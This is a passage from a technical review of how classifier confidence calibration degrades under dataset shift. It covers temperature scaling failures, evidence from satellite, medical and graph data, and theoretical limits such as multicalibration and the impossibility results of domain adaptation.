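In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) ran such a graded test on satellite and aerial images. They used 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Eight had been trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs, and one was a baseline with random filters. The researchers left the encoders unchanged and trained a single layer on top of each one to classify the images in four datasets. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images.

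The table gives average ECE without scaling:

| Corruption | Encoder's pretraining images | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Satellite or aerial | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Cloud | Ordinary photographs | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise | Satellite or aerial | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
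| Sensor noise | Ordinary photographs | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Motion blur | Satellite or aerial | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Motion blur | Ordinary photographs | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Almost all of this error was overconfidence. Under cloud, average accuracy over the 16 encoders fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.34 at severity 3 and 0.15 at severity 5, where cloud covers the whole image. At the highest severities, a person might not be able to recover the label either. Severities 1 and 2 are more relevant to ordinary use, and the damage was already large there.

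Lehmann and colleagues fitted each temperature on 400 clean images. At cloud severity 3, temperature scaling changed the average ECE of the satellite-pretrained encoders from 0.400 to 0.403, and that of the encoders pretrained on photographs from 0.241 to 0.251. Some individual encoders changed much more, in both directions. Scaling raised ECE for ten of the 16 encoders and lowered it for six. The largest increase was 0.069, for Swin-Tiny, which had the lowest unscaled ECE at about 0.09. The largest decrease was 0.066, for Prithvi, which started at 0.59.

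Two alternatives also fell short. Averaging five separately trained top layers lowered ECE for 11 of 15 encoders at cloud severity 3, by at most 0.093. This is a weak test of ensembles, because all five layers received the same embedding from the same encoder. Replacing the top layer with a Gaussian process, a model that represents uncertainty about the function it has learned, roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

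Perhaps surprisingly, encoders pretrained on satellite images had higher ECE than the others at every severity of every corruption. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that these encoders' embeddings respond too little to image damage, so the top layer gets no signal to lower its confidence. In support, they found that encoders whose embeddings changed less tended to lose more calibration. The rank correlation was positive in all 15 conditions, with a median of 0.39, but statistically significant in only six. Panopticon was an exception, as its embeddings changed little but it was still among the least overconfident encoders. The two groups also differ in architecture, size and training recipe, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the pretraining images.

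### Medical images from other hospitals and scanners

Real changes of equipment can harm calibration as much as artificial cloud. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) trained white blood cell classifiers on images from one source, again adding a single layer to each of 15 fixed encoders. They tested the classifiers on three collections from different microscopes and laboratories, one of them partly photographed with a smartphone. Average ECE rose from 0.004 on source images to 0.35 on target images.

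Fitting the temperature on the source data lowered the target ECE only to 0.32. The classifiers were already calibrated on that data, so the fitted value was close to 1 and had almost no effect. When Sharma and Tapadiva fitted the temperature with labels from the target collection, ECE fell to 0.07. One temperature was enough to remove most of the error on these images, but it could not be estimated from the source data.

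The temperature fitted on source data can also be below 1, in which case scaling raises confidence even though the shifted data are harder to classify. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks on CheXpert to detect a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR. The fitted temperatures were between 0.75 and 0.82. On MIMIC-CXR, scaling changed ECE by no more than 0.006 in any of the four combinations of network and condition, and the Brier score stayed the same or got slightly worse.

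Zhang and colleagues stress that average confidence on wrong answers rose by 0.03 to 0.04 in all four cases. This is a real problem in a clinic, but any temperature below 1 has this effect, with or without a shift. It is more informative that the higher confidences did not improve calibration on the target X-rays. The temperatures are also uncertain because only 202 images were available to fit them.

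Temperature scaling can lower ECE even when it makes the predicted probabilities slightly worse by other measures. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026), the networks were 98 to 99% accurate on the validation scans but underconfident, so the fitted temperatures were 0.58 to 0.68, which raised confidence. The test scans were harder, and the networks missed about 16 to 18% of gliomas, one of the tumour types, but few scans of any other class. Scaling still reduced ECE in eight of nine runs, for example from 0.062 to 0.031 for one vision transformer, but the Brier score and NLL stayed the same or got slightly worse. This can happen when small improvements on many easy scans lower ECE while the few wrong answers become more confident, which raises the other two scores.

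### Choosing a model or method by its source calibration

If every model's calibration worsened by a similar amount, developers could still use source data to choose the best one. Lehmann and colleagues checked this with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.07 between the ranking of encoders by ECE on clean images and their ranking by ECE at cloud severity 3, and 0.39 when encoders were ranked by accuracy instead. With 16 encoders, neither value is precise, but agreement declined with severity under all three corruptions.

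The calibration method that ranks best on source data may not rank best on shifted data. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranks seven calibration methods by ECE on both kinds of data, using medical models that process images and text. On images of diabetic eye disease, the two rankings were unrelated or tended to be opposed for most of the eight underlying models. How closely the rankings agreed also depended on the calibration measure.

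In some fields, researchers have not made the comparison. Lehmann and colleagues reviewed 152 papers on foundation models for satellite and aerial data and found none that reported a measure of confidence calibration. Several methods for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, fit a separate temperature for each node. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) reviews five of these methods and reports that their developers trained and tested each one on data from a single distribution.

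## Why a temperature fitted before the shift stops working

On the white blood cell images, the best temperature for the same classifiers differed between the source data and the data from new laboratories. The best temperature therefore depends on both the network and the data distribution, and a change in either can make a previously fitted temperature wrong.

### How far confidence has to fall

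Subtracting the signed gap on the source data from the signed gap on the target data, and rearranging, gives

$$\text{gap}_{\text{target}} = \text{gap}_{\text{source}} + (\text{acc}_{\text{source}} - \text{acc}_{\text{target}}) - (\text{conf}_{\text{source}} - \text{conf}_{\text{target}})$$

If temperature scaling has brought the source gap to zero, the target gap equals the fall in accuracy minus the fall in average confidence. When accuracy drops from 0.90 to 0.70, average confidence must also drop by 0.20 to keep the gap at zero. The network is overconfident if confidence drops by less than that and underconfident if it drops by more.

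The equation is an identity, so it holds for every network, shift and post-hoc method. ECE is always at least as large as the absolute signed gap, so a network with a nonzero gap on the target data is miscalibrated there.

Under dataset shift, accuracy and average confidence can fall by different amounts. Average confidence falls only if the shift changes the logits, but accuracy also depends on the labels. The temperature was fitted using only labels from before the shift, so it may no longer match confidence to accuracy.

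### A temperature that corrects too little

Take a two-class network that gives every input the same margin $m$, the larger logit minus the smaller. Its confidence is $1/(1+e^{-m/T})$. Setting this equal to the accuracy $a$ gives the best temperature:

$$T = \frac{m}{\ln\frac{a}{1-a}}$$

The denominator is the log-odds of a right answer. Minimising NLL gives the same $T$ here, because all the margins are equal. With a source margin of 4 and an accuracy of 0.90, the log-odds are 2.20 and $T = 1.82$.

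Suppose a shift lowers the margin to 3 and the accuracy to 0.70. At $T = 1.82$, confidence falls by 0.06 to 0.84 while accuracy falls by 0.20, so the network is overconfident by 0.14. Without scaling, the gap would be 0.25, so the old temperature still helps but no longer calibrates the network.

| Temperature | Source confidence | Source gap | Target confidence | Target gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
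| 1 (no scaling) | 0.98 | +0.08 | 0.95 | +0.25 |
| 1.82 (best on source) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.84 | +0.14 |
| 2.50 | 0.83 | −0.07 | 0.77 | +0.07 |
| 3.54 (best on target) | 0.76 | −0.14 | 0.70 | 0 |

A temperature of 3.54 corrects confidence on the target data but leaves it at 0.76 on the source data, where accuracy is 0.90. This matters when both kinds of data keep arriving, as in a hospital that uses an old scanner alongside a new one. At $T = 2.50$, an equal mixture of the two has an average confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.80, so the signed gap disappears, but confidence is still 0.07 too low on the source half and 0.07 too high on the target half.

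The formula for $T$ implies that the source temperature still works after the shift if the margin and the log-odds fall by the same proportion. In the example, the margin fell by 25% and the log-odds by 61%. The margin would have had to fall to 1.54 for the source temperature to keep working.

### A temperature that does harm

Temperature scaling can worsen an underconfident network's calibration after a shift. Suppose the source margin is 1.5 and the accuracy is again 0.90. The raw confidence is 0.82, so the fitted temperature is 0.68, which raises it to 0.90. After a shift, the margin is 1.2 and the accuracy is 0.75. The raw confidence is now 0.77, a gap of 0.02 from the accuracy, while the scaled confidence is 0.85, a gap of 0.10. The shift had already turned underconfidence into slight overconfidence, and scaling raised the confidence further. The best temperature on the target is 1.09,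 which would lower the confidence instead.

Scaling reduces the calibration gap on the target data only if the raw network is still underconfident there by more than half of the confidence that scaling adds. In the example, scaling adds 0.08, so the raw network would have to be underconfident by more than 0.04. If it were underconfident by less than that, or overconfident, scaling would make the gap larger.

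A temperature fitted before the shift is more likely to make calibration worse if the network was underconfident than if it was overconfident. Shifts usually raise confidence relative to accuracy. An overconfident network is given a temperature above 1, which lowers confidence and so tends to help, but not enough. A temperature below 1, used for an underconfident network, raises confidence further. *Beyond Overconfidence* reports this effect for EVA, a recent image network that was underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. At the two highest severities of ImageNet-C, its ECE was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it.

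However, a fitted temperature below 1 can still improve calibration after the shift. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports that temperatures tuned on ImageNet worsened the calibration of a single ResNet on ImageNet-C but improved that of ensembles with more than three members. The ensembles' temperatures were below 1, which raises confidence, so the unscaled ensembles were probably still underconfident on the corrupted images.

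### Far from the data, a ReLU network becomes certain

In the examples, the margin shrank under shift. It can also grow. Many networks use an activation function named ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that scaling up almost any input to such a network eventually drives its confidence to 1. The proof has four steps:

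1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat boundaries. Within each region, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $z(x) = Vx + b$.
2. Multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot re-enter a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one.
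3. In that last region, the lead of class $k$ over class $j$ is $\alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (b_k - b_j)$, where $v_k$ is row $k$ of $V$. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ therefore pulls ahead of every other class without limit.
4. As all its leads grow, the softmax gives that class a probability that tends to 1.

Dividing the logits by $T$ divides the top logit's lead over each of the others by $T$, but the leads still grow without limit, so confidence still approaches 1 at every finite temperature. A higher temperature only moves the point of near-certainty further out. With two classes, a confidence of 0.999 requires an unscaled lead of 6.9 at $T = 1$ and 12.6 at $T = 1.82$.

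The theorem requires that no two rows of $V$ be identical in the last region and that no two classes tie for the largest $v_k \cdot x$, which happens only in rare directions. The network may contain convolutions, residual connections and pooling, but its logits must be piecewise linear in this sense. Layer normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on the input, so the theorem does not cover networks that use it, including most transformers.

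The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit, which is its most restrictive condition in practice. Pixel values have a maximum, so, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem does not apply directly to images. They tested the construction by multiplying random noise images until a network was 99.9% confident. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Most of the resulting images had pixel values outside the permitted range, but when the researchers forced the values back into it, at least 98.7% of the images still received a confidence above 0.95. Networks can therefore be overconfident within the permitted range too, at least on noise constructed to make them so.

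Real photographs from other datasets had a milder effect. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell from 0.95 on its own test images to between 0.74 and 0.80 on four unrelated collections, contrary to what the limit might suggest. Accuracy fell much further, from 0.91 to about zero, because very few of the new images belonged to any of the ten classes. By the accounting above, a drop in confidence of about 0.2 was far too small.

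### Why confidence usually falls under realistic shifts

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, argue that scaling up inputs is a misleading model of shift. It is the most obvious way to create an outlier in a plot with two input dimensions, but image, text and audio inputs have bounded ranges, and new data differ mainly in content. A network's later layers respond to features that distinguish the training classes, and unfamiliar inputs tend to contain fewer of these features or combine them unusually.

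This affects confidence through the length of the feature vector $\phi$ that enters the last layer. Leaving out the small constant terms, the logit of class $k$ is

$$z_k = \|w_k\|\,\|\phi\|\cos\theta_k$$

where $w_k$ is the weight vector of the class and $\theta_k$ is the angle between the two vectors. Shortening $\phi$ divides all the logits by the same number, exactly as temperature scaling does. If the angles stay the same, a feature vector 25% shorter reduces a margin of 4 to 3, as in the first example. Keeping that network calibrated would have taken one 61% shorter.

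Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, measured how shift affects networks' outputs on eight datasets. They scored each shift by how easily a simple classifier could tell the new data from the training data. They then compared the outputs with the best prediction that ignores the input. For a classifier trained with NLL, this is the frequency of each class in the training data. As the shift grew, the outputs generally moved towards this prediction, both on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on drawings of ImageNet classes.

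Kang and colleagues propose that a trained layer mainly amplifies the directions that training inputs use. Features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions, so they shrink from layer to layer. This leaves the contribution of the network's constant terms, which by themselves gave an output close to the class frequencies. They found the same trends in networks with batch or layer normalisation.

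There were exceptions. Images altered deliberately to fool a digit classifier produced longer feature vectors and moved the output further from the class frequencies. In a network that estimates age from faces, blur moved the predictions towards the constant prediction, but speckled noise moved them away, perhaps because its rough texture resembles wrinkles. The supporting result on a set of Amazon reviews is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers kept only the shifted examples that the classifier got wrong, and a classifier tends to be less confident on its errors even without a shift.

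As a network's predictions move towards the class frequencies, its confidence falls, but the experiments did not test whether it falls enough to match accuracy. With ten equally common classes, a network that predicted exactly those frequencies would have a confidence of 0.10, which is calibrated if its accuracy is also 0.10. Before the predictions reach that point, accuracy can fall faster than confidence, as it did in most of the corruption benchmarks, where overconfidence grew with the severity of the corruption.

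Some of the shortfall arises before the logits are computed. A network can map an unfamiliar image and a familiar one to nearly the same final features, and no temperature can then give them different confidences. Pearce and colleagues estimated how common this is by training a ResNet on one of five small-image datasets and using the other four as unfamiliar data. In random pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the unfamiliar image had the higher entropy 88.4% of the time on average. Of the remaining 11.6 percentage points, they attributed 7.4 to overlapping features and 4.2 to confident extrapolation combined with ambiguity among the training classes. The 7.4 figure depends on how well they modelled the distribution of features, since any error in that model counts as overlap. The test measures only whether uncertainty ranks images correctly, and they caution that their results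 do not concern calibration.

### A formula for graph networks

None of these accounts predicts the best temperature for a new distribution. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, published in July 2026, derives one for a simplified graph network. Part of the derivation applies to any two-class classifier. Suppose the logit difference follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other, with the same variance $s^2$, and that the classes are equally common. Then Bayes' rule gives the accuracy at margin $m$:

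$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa m}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{2\mu}{s^2}$$

The confidence is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, so the network is overconfident when $\kappa$ is between 0 and 1 and underconfident when $\kappa$ is above 1. If $\kappa$ is the same for every margin, dividing by $T = 1/\kappa$ corrects them all, and a single temperature is enough for perfect calibration after a shift.

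The graph determines $\kappa$ through its homophily $h$, the probability that a link joins two nodes of the same class. The simplified network averages the features of a node's $d$ neighbours. Each neighbour contributes $+r$ if it shares the node's class and $-r$ if it does not, plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The average therefore has mean $(2h-1)r$ and variance $(4h(1-h)r^2+\sigma^2)/d$. If the network is calibrated on the source graph, then on the target graph

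$$\kappa = \frac{(2h_{\text{target}}-1)\,\bigl(1+4h_{\text{source}}(1-h_{\text{source}})\rho\bigr)}{(2h_{\text{source}}-1)\,\bigl(1+4h_{\text{target}}(1-h_{\text{target}})\rho\bigr)}, \qquad \rho = \frac{r^2}{\sigma^2}$$

With $\rho = 1$ and a source homophily of 0.8, if homophily falls to 0.6, $\kappa$ is 0.28 and the best temperature is 3.6. If it rises to 0.9, the network becomes underconfident and the best temperature is 0.62. At 0.5, the neighbours carry no information about the class, $\kappa$ is zero, and no finite temperature can calibrate the network.

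In simulations, the predicted temperatures closely matched those fitted with target labels, with a correlation of 0.99 and an average error of 0.11. The simulated graphs came from the model assumed in the proof, so this confirms the algebra more than its relevance to real graphs. An especially restrictive assumption is that every node in both graphs has the same number of neighbours, $d$. The variance shrinks as $d$ grows, so $\kappa$ is proportional to $d$, which drops out of the formula only under this assumption. In most real graphs $d$ varies widely, so by the paper's derivation one temperature would not suit every node.

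The experiments on five real graphs tested the weaker claim that one temperature fitted with target labels is enough. After noise was added to the node features, such a temperature reduced ECE to between 0.007 and 0.024 on all five graphs. The paper does not compare these temperatures with values predicted from the formula.

The paper also overstates two conclusions. It says that calibrators fitted on source data fail under shift, but the source temperature lowered ECE on four of the five graphs, for example from 0.132 to 0.052 on tolokers. It also says that added noise causes only overconfidence. (It calls this noise covariate shift, although the noise also changes the label probabilities for a given input.) On the remaining graph, roman-empire, the signed gap went from −0.07 to +0.57 as the noise increased, so that network began underconfident, like the one in the second worked example.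 This was also the only graph on which the source temperature raised ECE, from 0.145 to 0.206.

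## Why calibration on an unknown distribution cannot be guaranteed

The formula for graph networks predicts a temperature for the target graph only under the assumption of one particular kind of shift. A guarantee for an unknown target distribution would have to hold without such an assumption. The strength of any guarantee depends on whether the new inputs lie within the support of the source distribution (the set of inputs it can produce) and whether each input's label probabilities stay the same.

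### Calibration averages over inputs with equal confidence

Suppose a two-class network assigns confidence 0.8 to every image in two equally large source groups. It classifies all of group A correctly but only 60% of group B, so its overall accuracy is 80% and it is calibrated on the source data. It would be overconfident by 0.2 on a target made only of group B, and underconfident by 0.2 on one made only of group A.

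Temperature scaling can't separate the two groups, because two-class inputs with equal confidence keep equal confidence at every temperature.

In *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, Pampari and Ermon (2020) used synthetic data to show that a model calibrated on one distribution can be miscalibrated on another. They drew source and target inputs from normal distributions with different covariances, but kept the label probabilities for any given input the same. They then recalibrated a small network on source data with isotonic regression. Among source points with a predicted probability between 0.7 and 0.8, 70 to 80% were positive, as calibration requires. Among target points in the same range, nearly all were positive.

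Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove that for every calibrated two-class predictor, the inputs can be grouped so that the output for each input is the frequency of the positive class in its group. A covariate shift can change the mix of inputs in a group, and therefore the frequency of the positive class.

### The condition for surviving every covariate shift

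Let $c(x)$ be the confidence at input $x$ and $a(x)$ the probability that the network's answer there is right. A covariate shift leaves $a(x)$ unchanged, because both the answer and the label probabilities at $x$ stay the same. Confidence is then calibrated under every covariate shift within the source support if and only if

$$c(x) = a(x) \quad \text{for almost every source input } x$$

"Almost every" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. "Within the support" here means that any set of inputs with zero probability under the source distribution also has zero probability under the target distribution.

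For the "if" direction, when the equation holds, the model has probability $v$ of being correct on every target input with confidence $v$, except on a set of inputs with probability zero. Its average accuracy over those inputs is therefore $v$, however the shift weights them.

For the "only if" direction, suppose the equation fails on a set of inputs with positive probability. Then either the inputs with $c(x) > a(x)$ or those with $c(x) < a(x)$ have positive probability. Suppose it is the overconfident inputs, and call their set $B$. Choose as the target the source distribution restricted to $B$, which is a covariate shift within the support. The signed gap on this target is

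$$\mathbb{E}_S\bigl[c(x) - a(x) \mid x \in B\bigr] > 0$$

A calibrated network has a signed gap of zero, so this one is not calibrated on the target. If only the underconfident inputs have positive probability, the same construction gives a negative gap. $\square$

With two classes, the condition also forces the network to be as accurate as possible. The larger of the two predicted probabilities is at least 0.5, so if $c(x) = a(x)$, the network's answer is right at least half the time at almost every input, and choosing the other class would be no more accurate.

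Milder shifts allow less overconfidence. If no input can be more than $M$ times as frequent in the target as in the source, the worst overconfidence is the average of $c(x) - a(x)$ over the $1/M$ of source inputs where this difference is largest. In the example with groups A and B, $M = 2$ allows the target to consist entirely of group B, which gives a gap of 0.2. With $M = 1.5$, group B can make up at most 75% of the target, so accuracy is at least 0.70 and the gap is at most 0.10.

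Finite data can't establish the pointwise condition without further assumptions. A collection of photographs usually contains each image once, with one label, so it can't directly show whether the answer for a particular image had an 80% chance of being right. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) make the same point about fairness, writing that protecting every subpopulation "would essentially require perfect predictions", which no small sample can provide.

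Calibration is hard to guarantee even without shift. Gupta and colleagues prove that no parametric method, including temperature scaling, can guarantee approximate calibration for every network and distribution, however large the calibration set. Such methods can output a continuous range of values, so typically no two calibration examples share the same value. Histogram binning does have a guarantee of this kind because it outputs only a few values, and each can be checked against many examples.

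### Multicalibration: guarantees for a chosen set of shifts

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, which is stronger than calibration on the whole source distribution but weaker than calibration at every input. It requires a predictor to be calibrated, within a small tolerance, on every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, and any rule that a computer can evaluate from the input, such as a small decision tree, can define one.

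Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, use a version in which each group is a weighting function $h(x)$. Most of this literature concerns two-class outcomes, but the definition carries over to top-label calibration if the outcome $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\bigl[(r - v)\,h(x) \mid c(x) = v\bigr] = 0 \quad \text{for every } v \text{ and every } h \text{ in the collection}$$

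Setting $h(x) = 1$ everywhere gives ordinary calibration. A more useful choice is the density ratio $w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, which measures how much more frequent each input is on the target. Under covariate shift, the target accuracy at confidence $v$ is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_S[w(x)\,r \mid c(x) = v]}{\mathbb{E}_S[w(x) \mid c(x) = v]}$$

and the multicalibration condition with $h = w$ makes this fraction equal to $v$. The network therefore stays calibrated on any target whose density ratio is in the collection, a result that Wu and colleagues credit to Kim and colleagues.

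For a target made only of group B, the ratio is 0 on A and 2 on B. At confidence 0.8, the weighted average is $\tfrac12 \cdot 0 \cdot 0.2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2 \cdot (-0.2) = -0.2$ instead of zero. A developer whose source data includes group B can thus find the problem before any shift occurs. Lowering the confidence on B to 0.6 and raising it on A to 1.0 fixes the problem, but this is possible only if an image's group can be determined from the inputs.

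The usual algorithm works by repeated correction:

1. Start with the trained model's predictions and some held-out labelled source data.
2. Search the collection for the group and range of predictions with the largest bias.
3. Move the predictions there towards the observed frequency.
4. Repeat until every remaining bias is below the tolerance.

The collection of groups can be large, because the number of labelled examples in the simplest bound of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. A million groups need only twice as many examples as a thousand. The running time, however, grows in proportion to the number of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that the correction need not increase the squared distance from the true probabilities. However, Ye and Li report a trade-off between multicalibration and average loss in *Multicalibration Boosting*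 (2026), and they stop the corrections early to limit overfitting.

The method is attractive when one dataset must serve many unknown populations. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Universal adaptability* as an alternative to propensity scoring, which reweights the source data separately for each target population. In slides presented at ICERM, a mathematics institute, Frauke Kreuter, one of the five researchers, gives the example of a large medical study whose results hospitals across the country want to apply to their own patients. The guarantee compares the estimated average outcome in each target population with the estimate from propensity scoring. It is therefore about an overall average, like the signed gap, and does not imply calibration at each level of confidence.

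How well calibration transfers to a new population depends on the collection of groups. Ye and Li extend the theory to weaker assumptions and find that the transfer works to the extent that the functions learned during correction can represent the density ratio between the target and source distributions. A developer who knows nothing about the target can't check this. A larger collection covers more shifts, but if it includes every possible group, the requirement becomes $c(x) = a(x)$ again.

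Some theoretical guarantees are also very weak in practice. Wu and colleagues prove that a sufficiently multicalibrated predictor has nearly the lowest possible squared error on every target in a set of covariate shifts. For a predictor with ten output values, their bound guarantees an error within 0.03 of the best possible only if the squared multicalibration error is below about $4 \times 10^{-17}$.

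Changes in the label probabilities are harder still. Wu and colleagues let the weighting functions depend on the label as well as the input, so that density ratios can describe such changes. The true label probabilities always satisfy the condition when the functions depend only on the input, but there may be no predictor that satisfies it when they also depend on the label. For example, the function $h(x,y) = y$ would require the prediction to equal the label every time, which is impossible if the labels contain any randomness.

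### Outside the support, two worlds fit the same data

The covariate shift assumption places no useful constraint on the labels of inputs that the source never produces. If all the target inputs are of this kind, two worlds are possible: one where the network's answer is right on every target input, and one where the label is always a different class from the network's answer. The source data and the unlabelled target inputs are identical in both worlds. Both also satisfy the covariate shift assumption, because no source label contradicts either set of target labels.

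The network's confidences can depend only on what is observable, so they are the same in both worlds. Let their average on the target be $\bar c$. If every answer is right, accuracy is 1 in every bin and the ECE is $1 - \bar c$. If every answer is wrong, accuracy is 0 and the ECE is $\bar c$. The two errors sum to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. This holds for any calibration method, even one with unlimited source data and unlabelled target inputs.

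Always answering with low confidence does not guarantee calibration. With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 0.1, which gives a calibration error of 0.1 if every answer is wrong and 0.9 if every answer is right. A confidence of 0.5 has the smallest worst-case error, but that error is 0.5 in both cases. With two classes, confidence can't go below 0.5.

Assigning low confidence to unfamiliar inputs may still be sensible. A hospital might accept many needless referrals to a doctor to avoid a few confident errors. But that choice rests on how harmful each kind of mistake is, and the hospital could not read the resulting confidence scores as the probability of a correct answer.

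The argument also applies when only some target inputs lie outside the support. If a fraction $q$ of them do, the accuracies in the two worlds differ by $q$ while average confidence is the same. The signed gaps between confidence and accuracy then also differ by $q$, so at least one has magnitude $q/2$ or more. With 10% of the inputs outside the support, no method can guarantee an ECE below 0.05.

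### Learning from unlabelled target inputs

An obvious response is to use the unlabelled target inputs to train a better classifier. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked when this can succeed. Their learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, and must return a classifier with low error on the target. They considered three assumptions:

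- The change from source to target is a covariate shift.
- The source and target inputs have similar distributions, as measured on the regions where two classifiers of the chosen type can disagree.
- Some classifier of that type has low error on both source and target.

Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift is not enough when combined with only similar inputs or only a good common classifier. For either pair of assumptions, any learner, and any sample sizes, some distributions satisfy both assumptions but give the learner an error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. An earlier result showed that similar inputs and a good common classifier are enough together, so adding covariate shift to them provides no further benefit.

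In one example, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered points, all with label 1. As the spacing shrinks, the share of inputs in any interval becomes almost the same for both distributions. Yet a threshold classifier trained on the source gets nearly every target point wrong. The covariate shift assumption still holds, because no point belongs to both sets and so no point has conflicting labels.

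The proof that covariate shift and similar inputs are not enough uses a second possible target, in which the even-numbered points have label 0. The learner can't tell the two targets apart, and any classifier's errors on them add up to 1. The theorem concerns classification error, but the same two targets give the calibration bound of 1/2 for any classifier and confidences the learner returns.

The examples use disjoint supports for simplicity, but Ben-David and colleagues point out that the problem persists if every missing point has a tiny probability on the source, because a finite sample would probably contain none of those points. Overlap between the supports therefore helps little in practice unless the source data include enough examples from the overlap. Ben-David and colleagues also show that reweighting the source sample to resemble the target can greatly improve a classifier in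 one task and ruin it in another, even when the available data can't distinguish the two tasks.

Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that the total sample size needed for domain adaptation can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about the source and target distributions. They also describe settings in which most of that sample can be unlabelled target inputs, so only a modest number of labels is needed.

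### Why the kind of shift has to be assumed

Suppose the source and target supports overlap completely, and a developer knows both the source distribution $p_S(x,y)$ and the distribution of target inputs $p_T(x)$ exactly. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) shows that this is still not enough to determine a classifier's accuracy on the target. Its Proposition 1 states that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if the known distributions and the assumptions about the shift leave only one possible $p_T(y \mid x)$.

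If only one set of label probabilities is possible for the target inputs, it determines a classifier's accuracy. If two sets, $P$ and $P'$, are possible and differ on some target inputs, the accuracy of some classifiers cannot be determined. For example, suppose a classifier answers each of those inputs with a label that is less likely under $P$ than under $P'$. Its accuracy is lower under $P$, but we cannot observe which set is true.

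Assuming either covariate shift within the source support or label shift is enough to identify the target label probabilities. But the two assumptions can lead to different probabilities from the same observations, so, by Corollary 1, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two normal distributions. Let $x$ be a blood measurement with variance 1 and a mean of −1 in healthy people and +1 in ill people. In the source population, 90% of people are healthy. In the target population, the measurements follow an equal mixture of the two distributions. Label shift could explain this change if half the target population is ill. Covariate shift could also explain it if high measurements are more common but the chance of illness at each measurement is the same as in the source population.

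Consider a classifier that knows the source probabilities exactly and uses them as its confidences. It is calibrated on the source, with an accuracy of 0.93. On the target, its average confidence is 0.863 under either explanation, because confidence depends only on $x$. Its accuracy is not the same:

| Explanation | Average confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.863 | 0.863 | 0 |
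| Label shift | 0.863 | 0.721 | +0.14 |

The difference is especially large at some measurements, such as $x = 1$, where the classifier predicts "healthy" with confidence 0.55. That prediction is right 55% of the time under covariate shift, but only 12% under label shift.

Garg and colleagues claim that every classifier has a different error under the two explanations, but their proof contains a sign error. The claim fails, for example, when the two classes are equally common on the source and the classifier's threshold is halfway between the means. Both explanations then imply the same accuracy, and the source confidences for the chosen class stay calibrated under either one.

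The proposition about accuracy also limits calibration. A developer can compute average confidence from unlabelled target inputs, so the signed gap between average confidence and accuracy is identifiable if and only if accuracy is. In the blood-test example, the two possible accuracies differ by 0.14, so whatever confidences the developer assigns to the classifier's answers, the absolute gap is at least 0.07 under one of the two explanations.

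Conversely, knowing the target accuracy does not guarantee calibration. A developer can make average confidence equal to that accuracy and still leave some confidence levels too high and others too low. Non-identifiability is a claim about classifiers in general, so a particular classifier can still be calibrated under several explanations at once, as the exception with equally common classes shows.

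### Real shifts are not worst cases

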